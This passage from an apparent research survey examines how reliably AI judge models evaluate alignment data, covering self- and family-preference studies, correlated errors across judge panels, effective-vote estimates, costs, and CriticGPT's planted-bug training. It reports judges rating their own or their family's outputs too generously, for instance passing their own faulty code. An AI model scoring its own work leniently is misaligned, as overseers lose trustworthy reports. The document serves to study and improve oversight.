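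√(2*v* ln *K*),

apart from any error common to all answers to the question. Here *K* is the number of answers and *v* is, for bell-curve errors, the variance of the panel's average error. Raising *K* from 32 to 1,000 increases this limit by about 41 percent. Adding judges reduces *v*, but never below Var(*s*).

In a test on grade-school math problems, a panel of five judges chose among 32 answers to each problem from a small language model. The panel's choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's on average, and its scores overstated the answers' quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers. The plain average picked a correct answer for only 10 percent of the 120 test problems, though over a third had a correct answer among the 32. The model rarely solved these problems, so the result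 is weak evidence of how well panels select among mostly good answers.

The leap-year question shows how strongly selection can act on a misreading. Suppose the writer produces 32 answers, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of leaving out the caution. The chance that at least one answer is plain is 1 − 0.96³², or about 73 percent. A judge that applies the rule correctly would choose a plain answer whenever there was one, so the selected answer would be plain about 73 percent of the time. A panel that shares the misreading would choose a cautious answer unless all 32 were plain, which would almost never happen. If all 32 contained the same caution, the panel would raise every score equally. This wouldn't change the ranking, but it could lift a poor answer over a fixed cut-off such as 9 out of 10.

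Measuring the shared error requires an outside estimate of quality. If a stronger judge provides it, any random error in that judge's scores appears in the comparison as an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Unrelated errors are most plausible when the measures work differently, as with an exact check of a mathematical answer and a model's score. Two outside judges from different families were far from interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Alignment data mostly resemble the open-ended prompts, so a developer who uses a stronger model to measure quality still needs a way to check that model's interpretation of the rules.

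## Preference experiments: whether judges favour their own family's text

The simplest outside check is to have one developer's model write the alignment data and another developer's model judge it. This should remove *family preference*, a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model family higher than the text's quality warrants. How much this helps depends on how strong the preference is, which is hard to measure because a judge's high ratings of its family's text may be deserved.

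### Separating preference from quality

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, answer the same instructions and then judge the answers. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. Three models from other families, voting together, chose Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time. By that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that it favoured them.

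Chen and colleagues call the combined verdict of the three models the *gold judgment*. In their analysis, a judge chooses its own answer with probability *L*(δ + *b*), where δ is the true difference in quality, *b* is the judge's bias, and *L*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose the same answer with probability *L*(δ). The *DBG score* is the average of

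*L*(δ + *b*) − *L*(δ),

which the team estimates by subtracting the gold win rate from the win rate that the judge gives itself. The same bias has less effect when the answers differ greatly in quality. A *b* of 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points if the two answers are equally good, but only 1.6 if the judge's own answer already has a 95 percent chance of winning.

The gold judgments agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Chance would produce agreement on about 54, given how often each side favored the stronger model, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.43. The gold judgments are therefore a rather unreliable standard for detecting biases of two or three points.

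DBG also doesn't cleanly separate bias from incompetence. The smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, while a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 2.1 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that chose at random would give its own answers a win rate of 50 percent, and if their gold win rate were about 8 percent, its DBG score would be about 42 percent. Random errors make a strong model appear to underrate itself, which could explain the result for Qwen2.5-72B.

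Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer on six dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers. For each judge, the team fitted an equation of the form

judge's score = *a* + *h* × human score + *s* × own + *f* × family + error.

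Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. The constant *a* captures the judge's general leniency, and *h* measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. The full equation also adjusts for the dimension. With these accounted for, *s* is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and *f* is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

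The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a positive bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B gave itself a negative one, mainly because it marked its own answers down for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but they were about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

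This method assumes that the human scores capture quality well. If they capture it only partly, *s* and *f* will include some of the real difference between models. All three annotators gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models in an uninvolved family, so careless annotation is unlikely to explain them all.

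Some tasks allow a program to settle whether an answer is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took advantage of this by giving judges a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. One benchmark, IFEval, has criteria such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, asks for computer programs, and each criterion is a test that the program must pass. For each of 12 judges, the team looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

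ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A lenient judge passes many failures from every model, so leniency alone doesn't raise the ratio above 1. The family ratio replaces the judge's own failures with those of other models in its family.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38 percent, but on average only 1.9 percent of unrelated models' failures, for a ratio of about 20. Its family ratio was about 12. Ability explains some of this, since a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But even on tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 passed its own failures more than five times as often as Claude's.

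A model that writes a faulty program because it misunderstood the problem is likely to approve the program for the same reason, even if it has no preference for its own style. This result may therefore not be favoritism. If the same misunderstanding explains it, the ratio of 20 measures something very close to self-confirming data.

On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but few were clearly above it. There were several exceptions on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a ratio of 0.90, so both were stricter with themselves than with unrelated models, while GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54. HealthBench's criteria have no objective answers, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the standard. They also found that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly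 than when they checked a rubric, which is a reason to prefer rubrics where a pipeline can use them.

### A panel in which every family judges every family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference in four model families with downloadable parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and answers to 194 prompts, but no judge evaluated answers it had written itself. Each judge compared all six pairs of families in both orders on every prompt, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

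The team calculated the *support* each judge gave each family, meaning the share of comparisons that the family's answers won. If the judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a win. An obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. This comparison fails because it also picks up the quality of the answers. Write the support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c* as

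*P*(*j*, *c*) = ½ + *q*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*),

where *q* is how good the family's answers are on average and *g* is anything particular to that judge and that family. The *q* values add up to zero over the families, and the *g* values add up to zero over the judges and over the families. For a judge of family *f*, the obvious comparison then works out to

(4/3) × [*q*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)].

A family with good answers therefore appears to have a biased judge. Awuni and colleagues instead hold the candidate family fixed and compare the support it gets from its own family's judge with the average support it gets from the other three. Both quantities include *q*(*f*), so it cancels, leaving (4/3) × *g*(*f*, *f*).

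| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift from its own judge | Naive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

(The lifts come from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi had the same lift, although the naive score makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral. Yi's answers were the weakest, and Yi's judge gave them just under half of its support, compared with 42 percent from other judges. Across the four families, the naive score had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard estimate of answer quality, so it was mostly measuring quality.

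The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality barely changed the estimated effect. A repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points, although the lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer significant on their own. The size of the effect depends on the choice of judges, and it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

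The judges chose a different winner in 55.4 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8 percent. Random errors can't explain rates above 50 percent, because a judge that picks the better answer with probability *p*, independently each time, reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50 percent. Gemma was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Counting reversals as half a win cancels this bias, but also hides any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs where the judge was consistent, the lift was 21.1 points, though these pairs may be unusual in other ways. All four families date from 2024, and a current judge that attends more to content could show a larger or smaller lift.

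### Why a judge might prefer its family's text

One proposed cause is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. Researchers can measure familiarity by the probability a judge model assigns to each token in an answer. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned a typical token a probability of about 50 percent in their own family's answers and 25 percent in other families' answers. When the team added this difference to its statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

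Familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61 percent of the preference. Whatever makes a family's answers predictable to its judge, such as similar training, could separately make the judge rate them highly. Awuni and colleagues therefore call the reduction descriptive and suggest testing the cause by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

Pombal and colleagues found evidence that familiarity is not the full explanation. They sorted answers by *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the judge, and looked at the most predictable quarter. If familiarity explained everything, judges should treat their own failures and other models' failures about equally within this group. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench but close to 1 on HealthBench and IFEval, so the evidence comes mainly from code.

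The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. Awuni and colleagues had judges choose between answers to open-ended questions, where two good answers may differ mainly in style. Judging a program means finding its bugs, and a model can miss a bug in its own code however predictable that code is. A quarter of the answers is also a broad group, and a judge's own code may still be the most predictable within it. Familiarity probably explains preferences about style better than it explains errors of understanding.

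Judges might also favour their own text because they recognize it, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested in 2024. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. But a judge might instead guess that it wrote a program because it finds nothing wrong with it. Judges in *Who Judges Matters* never saw their own answers, so recognizing their own text can't explain those results, although they might have recognized their family's style.

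Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent with the attractive style, while that of Qwen2.5-7B's chat version fell only from 8.4 to 5.9 percent with the humorous style. The rewriting seems to have left the meaning mostly intact, so a good part of these judges' preference was for wording.

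In another test, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. After this training, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 percent, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 percent for the developers' own chat versions. The lower scores could mean that the judges became fairer, or that the two models now write alike and each judge favors both. In the second case, a low score would not indicate independence. Judges from different developers may have a similar problem if their training data overlap.

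The evidence on length is mixed. LiveCodeBench ratios were much higher for a judge's longest programs (5.3) than for its shortest (0.9), perhaps because long programs are harder to check. In *Play Favorites*, controlling for length barely changed the estimates.

### Checking its own labels or another model's

If self-preference were the main problem, a model should check its own work less well than another model would. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, using 1,881 messages from online mathematics tutoring. A model assigned each message one of 11 labels, such as "giving praise" or "probing student thinking", and wrote a short reason. Then either the same model or a different one reread the definitions and kept or changed the label.

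Average agreement with the reference labels was low without a check (kappa 0.32). It rose to 0.44 when another model did the checking and to 0.64 when the same model did. Self-checking helped most with labels that depend on what the tutor intended. The team plots results for the six mixed pairs and describes some of them, so the table gives kappas for self-checking and only directions for the rest.

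| Labels written by | Checked by Claude 3 Sonnet | Checked by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Checked by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | About 0.42 | Often improved | Plotted only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often lower agreement | 0.77 | Often lower agreement |
| GPT-5 | Conflicting descriptions | Plotted only | 0.73 |

The figure for Claude is calculated from the other two and the average of 0.64, though the paper's text puts all three models above 0.60. One passage in the paper also describes Claude's checks of GPT-5 as lowering agreement on several labels, while another describes them as consistently helpful for reasoning labels.

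The result suggests that an outside model is not always a better checker than the writer itself. Many of the original errors must have been slips, because the same model fixed them when it reread the definitions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing families. Claude 3 Sonnet is much older than GPT-5, and it is the writer or the checker in four of the six mixed pairs, so often either a weak model made the final decision on a stronger model's labels or a stronger model started from worse labels.

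The reference labels may also have favored Gemini. A researcher and Gemini each labeled every message. The team kept the label when the two agreed, and when they didn't, a second person chose between their labels without knowing which was Gemini's. About 88 percent of the final labels matched Gemini's. If the researcher and Gemini misread a definition in the same way, the reference labels include that error, and any checker that makes the same error scores higher.

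### What a judge from another family changes

A judge from another family should remove part of the stylistic preference. This matters most when the judge compares text from different sources, such as a human correction and the writer model's draft. If one model wrote every candidate, a preference that raised all their scores equally wouldn't change their ranking.

But the bonus may not be equal. In the running example, the writer adds a caution to 96 percent of its answers. The usual cautious answer about leap years is probably more predictable to a judge from the same family than the rare plain one. If the judge gives predictable answers higher scores, it will favor the caution even if it reads the rule correctly. A judge from another family may not have this preference, unless its developer trained it to be just as cautious.

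Using a judge from another family helps less with errors that both families make. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement among judges from five families on LiveCodeBench tests that every program had failed. The right verdict was always "fail", so the judges could agree more often than chance only by wrongly passing the same items. They did, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.15. On IFEval, which had only 60 such failures to judge, it was 0.31.

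The same five judges also voted as a panel. On LiveCodeBench, the majority vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4.2. A majority needed three votes, so whenever the panel passed one of GPT-5's failures, at least two judges from other families had passed it too. Those judges may simply have found the mistakes hard to see.

None of these experiments had judges apply a long specification that the writer had misread in a known way. The claim that a judge from another family can share the writer's misreading is therefore partly an inference from the errors that models share on code and simple instructions. The inference is plausible for "say how sure you are", because adding a caution is a natural reading of that rule. Models from several developers could arrive at this reading separately, or learn it from one another, since developers sometimes train on other models' output.

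Adding a judge from another family alongside the existing one takes only one extra judging pass, or 50,000 more judgments for 50,000 conversations. If the judge compares pairs of answers, each pair needs two judgments, one in each order, because of the reversals that Awuni and colleagues found. A developer that replaces the old judge instead avoids the extra pass, but can't find the items on which the two families disagree and have a person read them.

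## Panel experiments: how many independent votes several models provide

A developer can also use more than one extra judge, by forming a panel of models from several families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for such panels in a much-cited paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They reported that a panel of three small models agreed with people better than one large model did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Other researchers have since found that such panels usually provide about two independent votes.

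### The case for panels in 2024

Verga and colleagues built their panel from Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. In one group of tests, judges saw a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Human annotators made the same decision. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

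| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did every panel member on the first two. The panel scored at most 0.014 higher than its best member, and on HotpotQA it scored slightly lower. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was also partly due to its instructions. The team suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two answers, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

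The better argument for the panel is that it did well on every task, while the best single judge changed from one task to the next. When the judges ranked chatbots, the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. A developer who doesn't know which judge to trust can get results close to the best judge's by using all three. The three together cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30.

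### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli used a larger and newer panel of nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three sets of language-inference problems. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge chooses between two answers and the right choice is known.

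| Test | Mean φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. For the inference sets, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, and measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each level. The simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at those rates. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of that gap, or 13.5 percent when the items were sorted into ten levels. Difficulty could explain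 more, because some items may be hard for models without dividing people, but the panel would still give a developer the equivalent of two independent votes.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. If their errors were independent, a unanimous label would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, but it was wrong about once in 11. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. In about half of these 51 joint failures, the panel answered "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5 percent of all items. The judges evidently share a tendency to see contradictions where most people don't. Some of these readings are defensible, though, since on average 35 percent of the human annotators also chose the panel's answer.

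In Kohli's tests on MNLI, rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers left the number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent.

Using judges from different model families helped surprisingly little. On MNLI, the two pairs of judges from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven.

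These results are compatible with those of Verga and colleagues. Kohli describes their baseline as the average individual judge, though they mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which wasn't on it. Kohli compares the panel with its best member, identified afterward from the correct labels. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI, so the panel beat the average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. A developer without labeled examples may therefore do better with a panel than with a judge picked at random, while one with a few hundred can find a good judge and may not need the others.

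Kohli also estimates that people provide 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the models. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given, rather than following the same ten people across items. This treats annotators as interchangeable, which is a fair approximation for strangers drawn from the same crowd. The estimates are a poor guide to ten reviewers whom one company has hired and trained together, since they may have picked up the same habits. The human panel also has ten members, while the model panel has nine. Nine people with the same correlation would give about 5.5 votes on MNLI.

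Another weakness of the comparison is that it treats the crowd's most common label as the right answer. If the crowd misreads an item and all nine models read it correctly, the models' answers are counted as nine matching errors, which could exaggerate the models' correlation on the three inference sets. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel had even fewer effective votes on RewardBench, where the right choice doesn't depend on a crowd's label.

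### More capable models and more similar mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that models' errors become more alike, not less, as the models improve and the easy mistakes disappear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract mistaken people too.

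Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models make the same mistakes. On the first leaderboard, when both models were wrong, coming from the same company raised their rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 points. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more of their mistakes than two weaker models from the same company.

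Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models chose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would, and rescaled the difference as Cohen's kappa does. Two models that are each right 60 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3, or about 41 percent. If they actually agree on 70 percent, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

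Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects judging. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to questions on science, law and other subjects, without reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy (the remaining correlations were 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The study is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that they can't establish cause without a way to make a model less similar to a judge while keeping it equally capable.

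These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated Kohli's measurement with 32 judges from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They got 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. These are slightly fewer than Kohli got, even though the new panel had more than three times as many judges, most of them newer. By the Kish formula, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 in Kohli's panel. The new panel had up to five models from one developer, which may explain part of the increase.

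Li and colleagues also tested how well the panel predicts how people's opinions divide. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that a sentence follows and 40 say that it doesn't. The closer the judges' votes come to a 60–40 split, the smaller the panel's error. A random sample of people would also have some error, so the panel can be compared with the sample size that would do equally well. The 32 judges matched a sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.7 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of similar judges raises these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

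### Attempts to get more from a panel

Simple majority voting discards some information, so Kohli tried three other ways to combine the votes. The first estimates each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes alone, and the second gives accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one on any of the four tests. The third gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points, so a developer couldn't rely on it.

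Choosing the members more carefully works a little better. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges. Picking the most accurate individuals never gave the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors much more varied. The strong judges they replaced had largely repeated one another. But the team chose and measured the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

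In principle, a developer could choose a different judge for each item. In Kohli's data, at least one of the nine judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a perfect selector would score 94.9 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the majority. Reaching that score would require knowing the answers already. A practical selector would have to predict from the item alone which judge will be right, and the weak results from reweighting the judges suggest that this would be difficult.

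Requiring judges to agree unanimously is a simpler remedy, and computer code allows a strict test of it. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had 15 models with downloadable parameters write database queries for 82 requests, then kept the six best models as both writers and judges. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten separate databases. Every possible jury of one to six judges reviewed the 492 queries those six had written, accepting a query only when all members approved.

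The team scored juries by the share of correct queries they accepted minus the share of incorrect ones they accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60 percent of the incorrect ones. The best juries of two and three did slightly better. Juries of four and five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more of the correct ones. Results depended heavily on which model wrote the query and which models were on the jury. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored above 0.8 on queries from CodeLlama 34B, while CodeLlama scored about zero on its own queries. The best query-writing models got almost every request right, so the figures for incorrect queries are based on fairly few examples.

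Like unanimity, the common practice of sending only disagreements for further checking can't catch an error that every judge makes. Zhou and Lin (2026) studied this problem in *JuryProbe*, using three small judges from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They took true factual claims and corrupted half of them by changing a number or a name. The judges first decided from memory whether to accept each claim. When the changed number was one GPT-4o could detect, all three accepted the false claim 15.9 percent of the time, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names the rate was 3.1 percent, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

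JuryProbe measures both the correlation and this excess on a labeled sample. If both are high enough, and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, JuryProbe no longer relies on the panel's approvals. Instead, the same judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text.

| Policy | False claims accepted (numbers) | True claims accepted (numbers) | False claims accepted (names) | True claims accepted (names) |
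|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Reference only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Reference for every accepted claim (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Reference for every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Checking only disagreements against reference texts left about half of the false acceptances for altered numbers and 30 percent for altered names. Checking every approval removed them all, but the improvement comes from the reference texts, since the diagnostic only decides whether to use them. The check was also easy because these references directly contradicted the altered claims. When Zhou and Lin used a crude search tool to find references for scientific claims, false acceptances still fell from 21 to about 2 percent, but the panel accepted only about 30 percent of true claims, down from 60 percent.

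References can even lead judges to accept more false claims. Judges working from memory accepted 1.3 percent of false claims that contradicted themselves. They accepted 13.8 percent when they had a reference for every claim, perhaps because they were checking the claim against the text and overlooked the contradiction.

The hard part of applying this remedy to alignment data is finding a reference. An encyclopedia can settle how many days a leap year has, but quoting the rule "say how sure you are" again won't settle whether it calls for a caution, because the judges have already read the rule and misunderstood it. They would need a person's ruling on that case or a similar one.

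### Contested and value-laden text

Most of these experiments concern facts, code or the logical relation between two sentences. Judging whether an assistant was honest or suitably cautious requires more interpretation. Two of the studies included tasks closer to such judgments.

Li and colleagues had a panel of 32 judges decide whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic. At least 50 people had already rated each comment. The panel had 1.68 effective votes, fewer than on any of the inference sets, and predicted how people's opinions were divided about as well as 1.5 randomly chosen people. The lower figure may not be due to toxicity itself, because the panel's members differed from those in the inference tests and the sample included many contested comments.

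Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared those ratings with their own ratings of 450 pairs. For two typical models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Under the Kish formula, a panel of such judges could provide at most about 1.5 effective votes, however large it was. The correlation probably overstates the problem, because any oddity in the human rating counts as an error that all the models share.

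Neither task had a written specification, and adding one could raise or lower the correlation. Clear rules might give the judges something better to rely on than their shared instincts. But the judges might all misread the same phrase, or a text that supports several readings might divide judges that would otherwise have agreed. For the 50,000 conversations in the running example, about two independent votes seems a reasonable guess for factual slips, which resemble the errors in these tests. That estimate is probably too high for the needless cautions, which every judge might approve.

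### The price of an extra vote

Kohli calculated the average number of effective votes on MNLI for each size of panel that can be drawn from the nine judges. Dividing one by the number of effective votes that the last judge adds gives the number of passes through the data needed per added effective vote.

| Judges | Effective votes | Added by the last judge | Passes per added effective vote |
|---|---|---|---|
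| 2 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.04 | 25 |

If a judge reads 1,500 tokens for each of 50,000 conversations and writes 150 tokens in reply, one pass costs about $975 at the 2024 prices for GPT-4 Turbo. Adding a second judge then costs about $2,200 per effective vote gained, and adding a ninth costs about $24,000 per effective vote. The three small models that Verga and colleagues used would cost about $126 in total for one pass each. Putting a 34,000-token constitution in front of every conversation would add about $17,000 to each GPT-4 Turbo pass, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

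Two or three judges therefore provide most of the independence available, and the money for a fourth is probably better spent on people. The judges' disagreements can help people choose which items to read, but the benefit is limited. In Kohli's MNLI test, the majority was wrong on 280 items, and the judges disagreed on 251 of them. But they disagreed on 681 items in total, or 68 percent of the data. Having people read every disputed item would catch 90 percent of the panel's errors, while a random sample of the same size would catch 68 percent.

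## Planted-error experiments: which flaws trained critics find and miss

When a panel rejects a conversation, the next reader still has to work out what is wrong with it. A critic's comments make this easier, and they can also show how the critic interprets the rule. For example, a critic that interprets "say how sure you are" as requiring a caution on every answer would object that "366", the plain answer to a leap-year question, lacks one. Whoever wrote the rule could tell from that one comment that the critic had misinterpreted it.

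Researchers often test critics with *planted errors*, flaws they insert on purpose. They measure the critic's *recall*, which is the share of the flaws it finds, and its *false alarms*, which are the problems it reports where there are none.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Reviewers who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and assisted reviewers found the intended flaw in these 50 percent more often. But the models' ability to describe flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. Even a large model may therefore have relevant knowledge that never appears in its critiques.

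Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review computer code. It quotes the passages it objects to and comments on each. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. They also ran an existing critic three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this last requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler.

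The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own explanation. The contractor also rated whether each critique included the planted bug, omitted any other serious problem, or contained trivial complaints or made-up problems. A second model was trained to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

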